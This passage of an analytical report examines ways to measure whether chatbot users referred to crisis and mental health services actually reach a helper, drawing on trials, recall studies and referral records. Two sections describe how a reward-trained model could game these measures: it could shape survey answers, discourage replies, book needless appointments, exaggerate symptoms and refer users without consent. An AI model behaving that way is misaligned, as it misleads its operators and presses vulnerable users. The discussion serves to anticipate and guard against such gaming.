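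### The people nobody asks

A question in the chat reaches only users who return. Someone who called 988, found a therapist and lost interest in the chatbot will never see it, and neither will someone who died. Others may have switched to a different chatbot or turned off the memory the chatbot needs to ask the question.

Many users may never return to be asked. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that people soon abandon self-guided mental health programs, and that the most common number of therapy sessions people attend is one. Those findings don't come from general-purpose chatbots, which may lose fewer users because people also open them to do homework or plan dinner. But people who return to talk about the same problem are probably more likely than other users to still be without other help.

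The users who don't return include those with the best and the worst outcomes, so the operator can't tell whether the answers it has are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Adding more returning users to the sample won't fix this.

Shamblin's parents have had access to his account and thousands of pages of his chats, but the family's lawyers told CNN that they don't know whether he ever called 988. ChatGPT first gave him the number on June 2, and he kept using ChatGPT for more than seven weeks afterward, so it had time to ask whether he had called.

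## Asking the user hours or weeks later

A message to a user's phone or email can reach people who never open the chatbot again. It can also arrive after they have had time to call a helpline or see a professional. But many people ignore such messages, and those who reply may misremember what they did.

### The Koko trial

Koko is an app where people post about stressful situations and other users respond. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short automated exchange on the app would get more people in crisis to use services such as a suicide hotline or a crisis text line. Morris co-founded Koko.

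In August and September 2017, Koko's software randomly assigned 39,450 new users to a treatment group or a control group. Machine-learning classifiers and, in uncertain cases, human moderators then flagged 1,580 of them for posts that suggested a crisis. All 1,580 saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, Koko's bot also asked how likely they were to use the services, and anyone who answered "not likely" could read short replies to common worries. For example, a user who feared that a hotline would call the police could learn that this happens in less than 1% of cases.

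Five hours later, Koko sent follow-up questions by app notification, text or email, including "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Of the people asked, 652 (41.3%) answered. They started the survey a median of 11 hours and 12 minutes after seeing the services.

Among those who answered, 48.9% of the treatment group and 39.8% of the control group said yes. The 23% increase reported in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute difference is about 9 percentage points. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as a no, the rates fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the difference falls to about 4 points.

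Even the lower figures measure reported attempts rather than contact, because users were asked only whether they had tried. Someone who hung up while on hold could truthfully answer yes. The service is listed as "unknown" for more than 40% of the yes answers. Counting only those with a known service gives rates of 11.7% and 8.8% across all flagged users, and some of the people counted may not have got through either.

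Other yes answers are hard to explain. Users whom Koko flagged as in crisis could reply that they weren't. Of those who did so and later answered the survey, 40.7% reported using crisis services, a share similar to that of other respondents. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of them had been in crisis after all. People may also tend to say yes when a friendly bot asks whether they tried its suggestions. Nobody checked the answers with the hotlines, so we can't tell from the trial which explanation is right.

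The trial also found that users' intentions only loosely predicted whether they reported using the services. Among treatment-group users who answered the follow-up, 69.0% of those who had said they were "very likely" to use the services reported doing so, compared with 43.3% of those who had said "not likely".

Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that people may have given answers that made them look good. They recommend that future studies use objective measures, such as cookies, where possible. A cookie could show that someone opened a hotline's website, but not that a counselor answered.

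### What the silent users could change

Koko never learned what 928 of the 1,580 people did. The results depend heavily on what one assumes about them.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged users | 805 | 775 |
| Said they tried a service | 130 | 159 |
| Didn't answer | 478 | 450 |
| Rate if no silent user tried one | 16.1% | 20.5% |
| Rate if silent users were like those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
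| Rate if every silent user tried one | 75.5% | 78.6% |

If the answers Koko received were true, the real rate is between 16.1% and 75.5% in the control group and between 20.5% and 78.6% in the treatment group. The width of each range equals the share of people who did not answer, so an operator needs answers from 80% of its users to get a range of 20 points. The lower limits would be lower for actual contact, because some of the people who said yes had only tried to reach someone.

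The ranges overlap too much to establish which group did better. The extremes are far-fetched, since they require all the silent users in one group to have tried a service and none in the other, but even a modest difference could cancel the result. If 40% of the silent control users tried a service, the same rate as among those who answered, the treatment group's advantage would disappear with a rate of 33%, instead of 49%, among its own silent users.

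Researchers often narrow such ranges by imputation, predicting each missing answer from what they know about the person. Jaroszewski and colleagues did this 1,000 times, to allow for the uncertainty in the predictions, and got almost the same results as when they used only the people who answered.

Imputation assumes that people who look alike in the data behaved alike, whether or not they answered. Suppose two women in the same group both report suicidal thoughts and fall into the same risk category, but only one answers the survey. The method treats the other as equally likely to have tried a service. She may not have answered because she had called and felt better, or because she was ashamed of not calling. In either case the assumption is wrong, and no one could detect the error from Koko's data. Koko is anonymous and didn't record age, gender or location, so the predictions were based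 on little beyond what people had disclosed about the crisis.

Of the people who didn't answer, 50.6% were in the high-risk category, compared with 45.8% of those who did. The difference could be chance (p = 0.06), but an operator would want to know if its survey systematically misses the users in most danger.

The two groups answered at similar rates, 40.6% and 41.9%, which makes the comparison between them more believable than either group's contact rate alone. An operator that publishes a contact rate from a survey like this should at least give the response rate and the contact rate with non-respondents counted as not having made contact. Reporting only that "49% of users sought help" would hide that most users never replied.

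### Asking after four weeks and after one hour

The German service krisenchat offers text counseling to people under 25. Its human volunteer counselors may recommend that a user also talk to a therapist, a school psychologist, a parent or another adult. Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues (2023) surveyed such users four weeks later, through a link sent by WhatsApp or text message, for *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*.

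Of the 247 people in the analysis, 120 (48.6%) said they had contacted the recommended person or service. The survey then asked them whether an appointment or talk had taken place, and 102 answered. Seventy had already had one, 17 had one scheduled, 12 had found that no appointments were available, two hadn't reached anyone and one had been referred elsewhere. Baldofski and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that 87 of the 120 had already had an appointment or scheduled one. But a scheduled appointment isn't contact, so the follow-up question supports a contact rate of about 28% (70 of 247) rather than 48.6%.

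Those 247 people were also unusually cooperative, because all 539 users invited had completed an earlier survey and agreed to another message. The final sample was 13.2% of the users who had received a recommendation, which implies about 1,870 recipients. The 70 reported contacts are less than 4% of that total. The users had also already worked out with a human counselor whom to approach, so a chatbot that only displays a phone number may do worse.

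Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, recruited 74 American adults who had thought about suicide in the past week and sent them six short surveys a day for two weeks. When someone reported suicidal intent above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, an automated tool adapted from Koko's offered crisis services and responded to reasons for not using them. One hour after the person finished with the tool, the researchers asked in a follow-up survey whether the person had used a service.

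Participants answered this survey 165 out of 192 times, and nobody reported using a crisis resource. A separate survey every evening asked whether they had used any crisis resources that day. Three people reported one use each. One had called a crisis line, one had attended group therapy and one couldn't remember what they had used. Coppersmith and colleagues don't report whether these uses followed an offer from the tool. An hour may be too short, but the evening surveys suggest that waiting longer would not have picked up many more uses.

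The contrast with Koko is large. Coppersmith and colleagues point out that most of their participants had been in mental health care before, and that those who had called a crisis line rated its helpfulness 1.12 out of 5 on average, so they may have been harder to persuade. The questions also differed. A Koko user might count opening a link as trying a "resource", whereas the evening survey gave calling 988 as its example. ResourceBot participants viewed services from the app's list 199 times, far more often than they reported using one.

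### Checking answers against records

None of these studies checked what people reported against the services' own records. Researchers have done this for other kinds of care, usually by linking survey answers to insurance data.

*Discrepancies between survey and administrative data* (Drapeau, Boyer and Diallo, 2011) linked a Canadian health survey to the records of Québec's public insurer. According to the records, 637 respondents had received a mental health service from a doctor in the past 12 months. In the survey, 481 of them (75.5%) said they hadn't talked to a doctor about their emotions, their mental health, or alcohol or drugs.

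Among people whose latest recorded visit was within the past three months, 61% said no. The share was 79% at three to six months and 89% beyond that. Forgetting could explain the increase, but people with a recent visit probably also tended to have more visits, which would make the visits easier to remember.

Forgetting can't explain all of the underreporting. If a patient mentions poor sleep during a diabetes checkup, the doctor may add depression to the bill, and the patient may never think of the visit as mental health care. Among people who had seen a psychiatrist, only 37% said no. *A Comparison of Self-Reported Use of Behavioral Health Services* surveyed 1,012 Medicaid patients in Minnesota, all of whom had received mental health care. Its long question listed counseling, treatment or medicine for problems such as stress, grief and marriage trouble, and only 15% said they had received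 none.

False yes answers matter just as much to an operator. The Minnesota survey couldn't detect them, since everyone in it had received care. *Agreement between self-reports and statutory health insurance claims data on healthcare utilization* (Garcia, Kliemt and colleagues, 2023) compared questionnaires from 274 patients of German psychiatric hospitals with insurance claims. *Accuracy of reported service use* (Somers, Moniruzzaman and colleagues, 2016) drew on interviews with 433 homeless people with mental illness in Vancouver, using calendars to help them remember when events happened. The percentages below are calculated from the published figures.

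| Study | Service and recall period | Recorded users who didn't report it | Reported users with no record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somers and colleagues | Emergency room, 6 months | 28% | 16% |
| Somers and colleagues | Any hospital stay, 6 months | 28% | 36% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Hospital stay, 6 months | 16% | 11% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Outpatient visit, 6 months | 35% | 4% |
| Drapeau and colleagues | Doctor, for mental health, 12 months | 76% | 36% |
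| *A Comparison of Self-Reported Use of Behavioral Health Services* | Counseling, treatment or medicine, 12 months | 15% | Not measured |

In Québec, only about 2.5% of people without a recorded service claimed to have used one, but they made up more than a third of everyone who said yes because few people had used a service. Few people are likely to use one after a chatbot's referral, too. Records contain mistakes, so some answers counted as false may have been right. Garcia and colleagues counted blank answers as no, as in Koko's lower figures, so their 35% includes both people who forgot a visit and people who skipped the question.

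Longer recall periods usually mean more forgotten visits. Drapeau and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bhandari and Wagner, mostly of general health care, that put under-reporting at 26.0% for periods of one to four months, 39.6% for six months and 50.3% for a year. But *Health Service Utilisation of People Living with Psychosis* (Dolar, Chatterton and colleagues, 2024) found no clear trend by length of recall among 104 Australians.

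Short recall periods have their own error, telescoping, in which people include events from before the period began. Dalziel, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of patient recall for self-reported doctor visits*, analyzed answers from 4,399 Australians with diabetes. Each person reported their doctor visits over the past two weeks, three months or year, depending on their day of birth. People given shorter periods were more likely to overreport visits than underreport them, while the opposite was true for longer periods. Answers for the shorter periods matched billing records better when the researchers included two extra weeks of billed visits, as telescoping would predict.

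Dalziel and colleagues concluded that a full year worked best, because errors in both directions tended to cancel out in the average. That helps someone estimating yearly visits, but an operator needs to know whether a contact followed a particular referral. A user who saw her therapist on Thursday and got a referral the following Monday might report the Thursday session. Starting the question with "Since Monday" helps prevent this.

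Distress may also lead people to overreport contact. *Self-reported use of mental health services versus administrative records* compared the two sources for 4,621 people in Ontario. Highly distressed people reported more visits than others, and the gap was larger in self-reports than in the records. Users who receive a crisis referral are likely to be distressed, so they may report more contact than took place.

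All of these studies cover doctors, hospitals and other established care over months or years. Someone asked on Tuesday whether they called 988 on Monday should remember better, but may be more embarrassed to admit they didn't. An operator can correct its totals for wrong answers only after measuring the error rates for its own question.

### How asking can change what people do

In the Koko trial, the bot asked only the treatment group how likely they were to use the services. Jaroszewski and colleagues note that this question alone may have led some people to use the services. They also found no link between the number of replies to common worries that people opened and whether they reported using a service. This fits the idea that the question itself increased use, although the groups were too small to rule out an effect of the replies.

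The later survey can also prompt people to seek help. Koko sent its notification after five hours, but at least half of those who answered didn't start the survey until six hours after that. A person who had forgotten about the list could have read the notification, called a hotline and then truthfully answered yes. That call would be real and perhaps valuable, but the follow-up message would be partly responsible for it. Both groups got the notification, so it doesn't spoil the comparison between them. But if a company surveyed its users for a month, published the contact rate and then stopped sending the messages, actual contact might fall.

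An operator could test whether an early follow-up question prompts users to contact a service by asking a random half of them after a day and again after a week, and the other half only after a week. If the half asked twice reports more contact by the end of the week, the early question may have prompted some of it. But those users may also have felt more pressure to say yes the second time, so the operator would need evidence from the services to separate the two effects.

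Asking can also make people less open. Coppersmith and colleagues warn, on what they describe as mixed evidence, that people who expect staff to intervene may under-report suicidal thoughts or stop responding. Their consent form told participants that the team wasn't monitoring answers in real time. A chatbot operator should likewise tell users what will happen if they answer "no". Some users will say "yes" if they think a "no" might lead to a call to their parents or the police.

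### When and how to ask

The one-hour survey was probably too early even for a crisis line. Four weeks can still be too soon for clinics, since 17 of the 102 krisenchat users who gave details were waiting for a scheduled appointment and 12 had found none available. The survey should offer "still waiting" as an answer so that the operator can ask only those users again. It should also be worded simply, since about 44% of krisenchat's respondents chose simplified language for the four-week survey.

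A follow-up message can reveal that someone sought help if other people can see their phone. Of the 127 krisenchat users who hadn't contacted the recommended person or service, 42 said one reason was fear that their parents would find out. Because "krisenchat" means "crisis chat", even a notification that showed only the sender could reveal this. A notification from a general-purpose app is safer than a text that mentions 988, provided it shows only something like "You have a question waiting" until the user unlocks the phone and opens the app. The user should choose the channel when the chatbot makes the referral, and should be able to refuse any follow-up.

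The follow-up message has to be safe even for vulnerable people excluded from the mailing list, because the exclusion can fail. krisenchat meant to leave out young users at risk of abuse or neglect, but 33 of the 280 people who completed its four-week survey belonged to that group and had received it because of a technical problem.

Reminders and payment probably bring in more answers, but many surveys in the ResourceBot study still went unanswered. Participants got a reminder if they hadn't opened the tool after five minutes, and they completed it 87% of the time, though the study didn't test whether the reminder helped. They received 25 cents per survey, plus a $1 bonus for completing at least five in a day. On average, they completed 56% of the daytime surveys and 67% of the evening ones, and 44 of the 74 participants completed a final survey that paid $3. These participants had signed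 up for research, unlike most chatbot users.

Paying every referred user would give some people a reason to fake a crisis. Sending one reminder and offering no payment seems a reasonable routine. The operator can then try harder to reach a small random sample of the people who didn't reply, as long as they agreed beforehand to further contact. Jaroszewski and colleagues also recommend making more effort to reach people who don't reply.

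Following up with a small random sample of the silent users can narrow the range a lot. Suppose Koko had picked 100 of the 478 silent control users at random and persuaded 80 of them to answer. Outcomes would then be unknown for only about a fifth of the silent group, so the control group's 59-point range would shrink to about 12 points, plus sampling error.

### How a rewarded model could influence a later survey

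A model rewarded for users' answers to a separate survey can still influence those answers earlier, during the conversation, just as it can with a fixed question in the chat. Hindsight feedback, in which the operator waits for the outcome before scoring the reply, doesn't remove this weakness. The risk is a prediction from how reinforcement learning works. Koko and ResourceBot don't test it, because they followed fixed rules and nobody trained them on the answers.

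The model might learn to stretch the meaning of contact. If it tells a user, "You've already reached out by opening that page," the user may sincerely answer yes to a survey question about whether they reached out. The model could also learn to be likable. In the Koko trial, 79.2% of the people who reported using a service rated the bot's help as good, compared with 70.2% of those who didn't. Perhaps the services helped them and they gave the bot some of the credit. But if people say yes more readily to a bot they like, a model could raise its reward by being likable, without getting more users to help.

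The chatbot could also influence who replies. Suppose 15 of 100 referred users make contact and 85 don't, and 40% of each group answers the survey truthfully. The operator gets 6 yes and 34 no answers, a rate of 15%. Now suppose the chatbot has told users, "Don't worry about the check-in if you didn't get around to calling," and only 20% of those who made no contact reply. The operator gets 6 yes and 17 no answers, and the rate rises to 26% even though no more users made contact.

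A specific question makes the first trick harder. The operator can announce the survey in fixed text, keep its wording and schedule out of the model's instructions, and search transcripts for places where the model brings it up. If the operator counts silence as a no, discouraging replies no longer improves the result, which is 6 out of 100 either way. But the model could then improve the result by urging users who seem likely to say yes to answer the survey, so the operator also has to check whether the response rate changes during training.

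## Confirmation from the service that received the user

If a clinic or crisis line tells the chatbot's operator whether it talked to the user, the operator gets a confirmation that doesn't depend on the user's memory or the wording of a question. The service can report back after a live transfer, after an appointment that the chatbot booked, or in reply to a written referral. Each method needs an agreement with the service, so none can confirm a talk with a friend. Law or policy also bars some services from confirming any contact with a person.

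### Live transfers

A warm handoff begins when the user agrees to talk to someone. The operator's software opens a call or chat with the service and attaches a reference number. A worker answers, the user replies, and the service's system logs both events under that number. Together, the two entries confirm that the user reached a worker. An answered call alone isn't enough, because an automated menu may have picked it up.

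According to Hepburn in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth, shows a flashing button when its software detects a crisis. The button lets the user connect directly to 988, the Crisis Text Line or 911. At the same time, a member of Therabot's care team calls or texts the user.

A member of the care team calls the user, so the team knows whether the user responded. If the user tapped the button instead, the team would know only about the tap unless the crisis line reported back. Some of the team's calls go unanswered, and some follow false alarms, when a user mentions death without intending to act. This kind of human supervision is feasible in a study but would be hard to extend to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users.

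### Appointments

If a partner clinic shares its calendar, the chatbot can offer free times and let the user pick one. The clinic's system creates the appointment and returns a booking number, which the operator can use later to look up what happened with the appointment.

An appointment counts as contact only if the user attended it. A missed appointment is one where the user didn't come and didn't warn the clinic. If an appointment was cancelled, the operator needs to know who cancelled it and whether a new one followed. A cancellation because the therapist was ill, for example, isn't evidence about the user's willingness to go. If a user cancels a Monday appointment and attends a new one on Thursday, the attendance rate is 50% when counting bookings and 100% when counting people.

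Clinics don't always update their calendars, so appointments from last week may still have the status "booked". An operator that treats every appointment as kept unless the clinic marked it missed will count these as contacts. They belong in a separate "unknown" category until the clinic records the outcome.

### How a status gets back to the sender

Health software often exchanges referral information through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that splits a referral into linked records. The sender creates a ServiceRequest, which describes the care the patient needs, and a Task, which links to that request and names the organization being asked to provide it. The receiving clinic updates the Task's status as it works, and the sender's software checks for changes or subscribes to notifications about them. A separate Appointment record covers the planned visit, and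 an Encounter record covers the visit itself.

| What happens | FHIR record | Contact? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator asks a clinic to see the user | ServiceRequest "active", Task "requested" | No |
| The clinic agrees | Task "accepted" | No |
| The user gets a time | Appointment "booked" | No |
| The user or the clinic calls it off | Appointment "cancelled" | No |
| The user doesn't come | Appointment "noshow" | No |
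| The user sits in the waiting room | Appointment "arrived" | Not yet |
| A clinician sees the user | An Encounter that has taken place | Yes |
| The clinic finishes with the referral | Task "completed" | Depends on the agreement |

A referral task marked "completed" is easy to misread because FHIR doesn't specify what has to happen before a clinic uses that status. One clinic might use it after the first session and another after three unanswered phone calls. FHIR provides a separate field, called business status, where the partners can record a more exact outcome, such as "first session held". An operator that wants to count contacts should ask for the business status or the Encounter record.

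### What California counts as a closed referral

*Closed-Loop Referral Implementation Guidance* (2025), from California's Department of Health Care Services, sets rules for closed-loop referrals in Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In a closed-loop referral, the receiving service reports back to the sender. Since July 1, 2025, the health plans that manage care for Medi-Cal members have had to track every referral to two programs, one that provides care managers for people with complex needs and one that offers practical support such as respite care and help with housing. The rules don't yet cover referrals to behavioral health systems outside the plans.

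A referral starts as "pending", when the provider hasn't looked at it. The provider can then accept it, decline it, start trying to reach the member, or close it. To close it, the provider has to give a reason:

- the member received services
- the provider declined the referral
- nobody could reach the member
- the member is no longer eligible
- the member no longer needs or wants the service
- the plan denied authorization
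- another reason

A closed referral normally confirms that the member got help only if the recorded reason is that the member received services. Suppose a plan closes 90 of 100 referrals, 40 because members received services, 30 because nobody could reach them and 20 because they declined. Its closure rate is 90%, but only 40% of the referrals led to a service. A company that advertises a high closure rate may therefore be closing many referrals without members receiving services.

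"Services received" doesn't quite match contact with a helper either. For care management, it means the first billable service, which excludes outreach, so a care manager could spend half an hour on an outreach call discussing a member's problems without closing the referral. But the practical support also includes medically tailored meals, and a first delivery could presumably close a referral even if nobody discussed the member's situation.

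Updates can arrive weeks after the event. Providers report monthly, and the plan then has up to seven business days to process the file and notify the referrer. If a member first receives a service on October 15 and the provider sends its file on October 31, the referrer may not hear until around November 10. Plans told DHCS that a claim for payment could take six months to arrive, but DHCS's *Closed Loop Referral (CLR) FAQ* confirms that the provider's report is enough to close the loop.

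A chatbot operator might not receive the notice. The duty to notify the sender doesn't apply when members refer themselves or when relatives or friends refer them. If a chatbot helps someone fill in their own application, the plan would probably treat it as a self-referral. The plan would still track the outcome, but it wouldn't have to tell the operator unless they had a separate agreement.

The scheme is too new to have a long record of closure rates. DHCS gave plans a year to get their systems working and scheduled active compliance monitoring to start in July 2026.

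### Limbic Access and the increase in referrals

Limbic Access is the best-studied chatbot that refers people directly to a health service. It appears on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services, which treat anxiety and depression in England and accept people without a doctor's referral. The chatbot checks whether a visitor is eligible, collects contact details and asks about symptoms. It then adds the answers to the service's electronic records.

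The NHS calls this application a referral, but it is further along than the referrals discussed so far because the user has applied to the service, not just seen a suggestion. It is an attempt in the six stages from suggestion to help.

In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used web forms. For each service, they compared referrals in a three-month period before the launch with those in a three-month period after it. They reported that referrals rose 15% at the services with the chatbot and 6% at the others. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2024. An independent review from The Mental Elf, *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, gives the underlying totals.

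| Services | Referrals before | Referrals after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Limbic Access | 30,690 | 36,070 | 17.5% |
| Matched services | 30,425 | 32,240 | 6.0% |

The percentages in the table are calculated from the totals. The published 15% seems to come from dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one, so it slightly understates the growth. If referrals to the services with the chatbot had grown only as fast as referrals to the others, the services with the chatbot would have received about 3,550 fewer.

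The four totals add up to 129,425, so the study's headline sample of 129,400 patients consists of all referrals to both groups of services, before and after the launch and by every route. Most of these people can't have used Limbic Access, because half the services didn't have it and the other half launched it only after the first period.

The evidence that referrals increased is fairly good. The figures come from national statistics that services have to report anyway, and the services launched the chatbot at different times, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. But the services chose whether to adopt it, and those that did may have been making other efforts to attract patients. Five of the six authors worked for Limbic and held shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant. Some results for smaller groups also changed between the preprint and the published paper. The reported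 increase among nonbinary people, for example, went from 235% to 179%.

### From a referral to treatment

These records prove that the services received more requests for care, but not that more people began treatment. The preprint nevertheless claims that about 14,000 additional patients "have found their way into treatment". That number appears to be an estimate of extra referrals, calculated by multiplying the 157,000 people who had used the chatbot by the nine-point difference in referral growth.

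Assessment comes after referral in the NHS pathway, according to the *Committee discussion* from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments and technologies for the NHS. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) cites national figures for 2021–22 in which 31% of referrals dropped off the waiting list before treatment. If the 14,000 extra referrals followed the same pattern, about 9,700 would have led to treatment.

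Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in the share of people who got an assessment, compared with the matched services. This is some evidence that the chatbot didn't just generate applications that never led to an assessment. With only 14 services in each group, however, the test could have missed a modest fall. Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study, called for research into whether better access leads to good treatment and outcomes, as Wigmore reported for City St George's, University of London.

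An average loss of 31% can also hide large differences between patients. *Characterising inequalities in accessing primary care psychological therapies services* found in national data that people with dementia were less likely than others to be assessed after a referral and then to enter therapy, because services more often sent them elsewhere or judged themselves unable to support them. An operator that sees only "referral received" would count these referrals as successes.

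The later study by Rollwage and colleagues followed patients further. It covered 64,862 people at nine services run by one provider, about a third of whom had come through Limbic Access. At these services, the chatbot let patients book a time for their assessment directly from the service's calendar.

| | Limbic Access | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
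| Average wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |

These waits affect how long an operator should keep a referral open. A 30-day window would catch many assessments but miss a large share of first treatment sessions.

Rollwage and colleagues counted someone as a dropout if they cancelled an appointment and didn't book another. This definition doesn't mention people who failed to appear, so the dropout figures aren't no-show rates. The analysis also seems to include only people who had already been assessed, since the tests of assessment length and waiting time use the whole sample. If so, it can't show how many people applied through the chatbot and never spoke to a clinician. Of the 64,862 people, the analysis of treatment waits included about 33,270, or 51%. The others may have needed no treatment, dropped out or still been waiting.

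The patients weren't randomly assigned to the chatbot. Those who used it had slightly milder problems on average and may have been more motivated. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity but had no demographic data on the patients who didn't use the chatbot. Most of the authors worked for Limbic.

In the study, only patients who completed the symptom questions could use the booking calendar. They waited 15.0 days for an assessment, compared with 20.2 days for those who skipped the questions, but dropout didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Easier booking may get people an earlier appointment without making them more likely to stay, though only 686 patients skipped the questions, so a real difference in dropout could have gone undetected.

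NICE has since given Limbic Access conditional approval in *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025). NHS services can use it and a similar product, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, while the companies carry out their evidence plans. This is a weaker endorsement than routine approval, and better data on what happens after the referral could still be collected.

### Assistants inside a care provider

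A company that both runs the assistant and provides the care doesn't have to wait for another organization to report back. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* evaluated Limbic Care, which supports patients between clinician-led group therapy sessions. The study covered 244 patients in five NHS services. They were all already in treatment, so the service could see who came to the next session, but their attendance can't show that the assistant brought them into care.

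Spring Health, an American company that provides mental health care through employers and health plans, shows how much a single provider can observe. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko et al., 2025) followed 6,131 people whose answers to a questionnaire indicated suicidal thoughts and who had not received treatment through the company's platform in the previous six months. The study did not involve a chatbot, but a chatbot on the same platform could use the same records.

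Staff tried to contact each person by phone and email and reached 49% within 24 hours (71% of people at immediate risk and 39% of the rest). Because staff logged their attempts, the company could tell unanswered calls from conversations. It could also see bookings, attendance and later sessions. Over six months, 93.3% of the whole group attended at least one therapy or medication appointment. Half of those who attended had their first appointment within 6.9 days.

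That attendance rate would be a poor forecast for users of a general-purpose chatbot. These people had registered with a mental health provider and filled in its questionnaire, and they could usually get an appointment within two days. Their therapy sessions were fully covered up to a limit. A ChatGPT user who sees a helpline number has none of these advantages.

People whom the staff reached had more than twice the odds of attending an appointment, but this doesn't prove that the call made the difference. People who were more optimistic about treatment were easier to reach, and although Graupensperger and colleagues adjusted for this, the groups could still differ in other ways. Among people at lower risk whom nobody reached, 32% still booked an appointment within 72 hours. The voicemails and emails may have prompted some of them, while others would probably have booked anyway. All the authors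 worked for Spring Health.

Even a provider's complete records cover only the care it provides. If a Spring Health member visits a private therapist or calls 988, the company has no record of it unless the member mentions it. The study's group of people without recent treatment could therefore include some who were already getting care elsewhere.

### Missing, late and mismatched records

A chatbot operator that is separate from the care provider first has to match its user to one of the provider's patients. Someone may use the chatbot under a nickname and give the clinic their legal name. A reference number solves this if the user books through the chatbot's link, but not if they look up the clinic and phone it.

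Matching by personal details can miss a real match if someone's surname has changed, or create a false one if family members share a phone number. Placeholder values can also create false matches. Under Medi-Cal's rules, a plan that doesn't know a member's phone number may enter ten zeros, so software that matched on that field alone would treat all those members as the same person.

Duplicate referrals can add false failures to the count. If two organizations refer the same Medi-Cal member to the same service, the plan has to record both referrals, and it may record the second as denied if the member already has authorization. A simple tally would then include a failure, even though the member may be meeting a care manager every week. The operator should group all referrals for the same need into one episode, as it would with repeated suggestions in a chat.

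Some users reach a service without the operator ever receiving a confirmation. Suppose 100 users talk to someone at a partner clinic. The operator can't match 10 of them, and the clinic forgets to update another 15, so the confirmation rate, the share of real contacts that produce a confirmation, is 75%. If the operator counts a missing confirmation as no contact, it will miss a quarter of the clinic's contacts, as well as everyone who found a different therapist. It should report "no contact" only when the clinic has said so, and count the remaining cases separately as "unknown".

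Payment can also distort the records. A clinic that earns a fee for each confirmed client has a reason to record a two-minute eligibility check as a first session. If the clinic instead pays the chatbot's operator for each client, the clinic has a reason to underreport clients, and the operator has a reason to send people who don't need care. One remedy is to pay the same amount for every final status, including missed appointments, so that nobody gains from reporting one status over another.

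Comparing closed referrals with claims can expose some errors. If a provider reports that a member received a service but no claim follows within six months, the plan should ask why. A matching claim is weaker evidence than it looks because the same provider wrote both records. Asking a few consenting users whether they saw someone on the recorded date would be better.

### How a model could still inflate the count

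The service's attendance record is the hardest of the four kinds of evidence to game, and much harder to fake than a user's answer. To produce one, the chatbot would have to get a person in front of a clinician or get the clinic's staff to record a meeting that didn't happen.

The service's record can't independently confirm that the user arrived if the chatbot can edit it. A chatbot that makes appointments needs permission to create them in the clinic's calendar, but only the clinic's staff, or software the chatbot can't control, should be able to mark them as kept or close a referral.

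The model could also raise the number of genuine appointments by booking people who don't need them. In an invented example, one chatbot makes 100 appointments for users who want to see a therapist, and 70 attend. A second chatbot offers an appointment to anyone who sounds sad and keeps asking until they agree. It makes 300 appointments, and 110 people attend. Training that rewards each kept appointment would favor the second chatbot, even though its users missed 190 appointments. Some of the 40 extra visits are worthwhile, since some reluctant people need care, but the attendance record can't show which ones.

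Rewarding the share of appointments kept wouldn't solve the problem, because the model could raise its score by booking only people who seemed certain to attend and ignoring ambivalent people, who may need more help.

Live transfers have the same weakness. A chatbot could connect users to a crisis line whenever they mention a bad day. A counselor would answer, the user would say it was a mistake, and the service would log a two-way exchange. A system that records only who spoke would count this as contact, even though the two never discussed a problem.

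The provider in the study by Rollwage and colleagues used symptom scores to decide how long an assessment each patient needed. If a rewarded model filled in the form and summarized the user's symptoms itself, it might learn to exaggerate them so that the service would accept the referral. No study mentioned here has observed this, but the incentive would exist. Letting users answer standard questions themselves, as Limbic Access does, removes most of the opportunity.

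Users may not know that someone has referred them. Health plans told DHCS that this often happens with care management in Medi-Cal, where people make the referrals. A chatbot could refer users without their knowledge far more often. Before sending anything, the operator should show the user a fixed screen that the model can't alter, with the name of the service, the time of the appointment and a decline button as prominent as the accept button.

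The operator should also track missed and cancelled appointments, and ask the service how often its staff thought a referral was unnecessary or the user said they hadn't wanted it. If these numbers rise along with attendance during training, the model is probably pressing users too hard to accept referrals. Unnecessary appointments also take up times that other patients on the waiting list could have used.

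## Signals the platform can record by itself

An operator that has no agreement with a clinic or crisis line can still look for signs of contact in its own logs and on the user's phone, without asking the user or needing a report from a counselor. But almost all of these signals record something near the contact, such as a tap on a button or a phone's arrival at a building, rather than the conversation itself.

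### From the screen to the waiting room

The table starts with the signals furthest from actual contact. An error here means a wrong conclusion about whether contact happened, so a correctly logged tap is still a false positive if the user reached nobody.

| Signal | What the operator needs | What it proves | Commonest false positive | Commonest false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource displayed | Its own logs | The number or link was on the screen | The user ignores it | The user finds the number elsewhere |
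| Link or call button tapped | A log of taps | Someone pressed the button | The user backs out | The user dials by hand or from another phone |
| Phone app opened | An installed app that can tell when it has opened the dialer | The phone was ready to call | The user never presses "call" | The user texts the service instead |
| Call lasted a set time | Access to the call log, or a call placed through the operator's own system | The line stayed open that long | Hold music or a recorded menu | A short but useful call |
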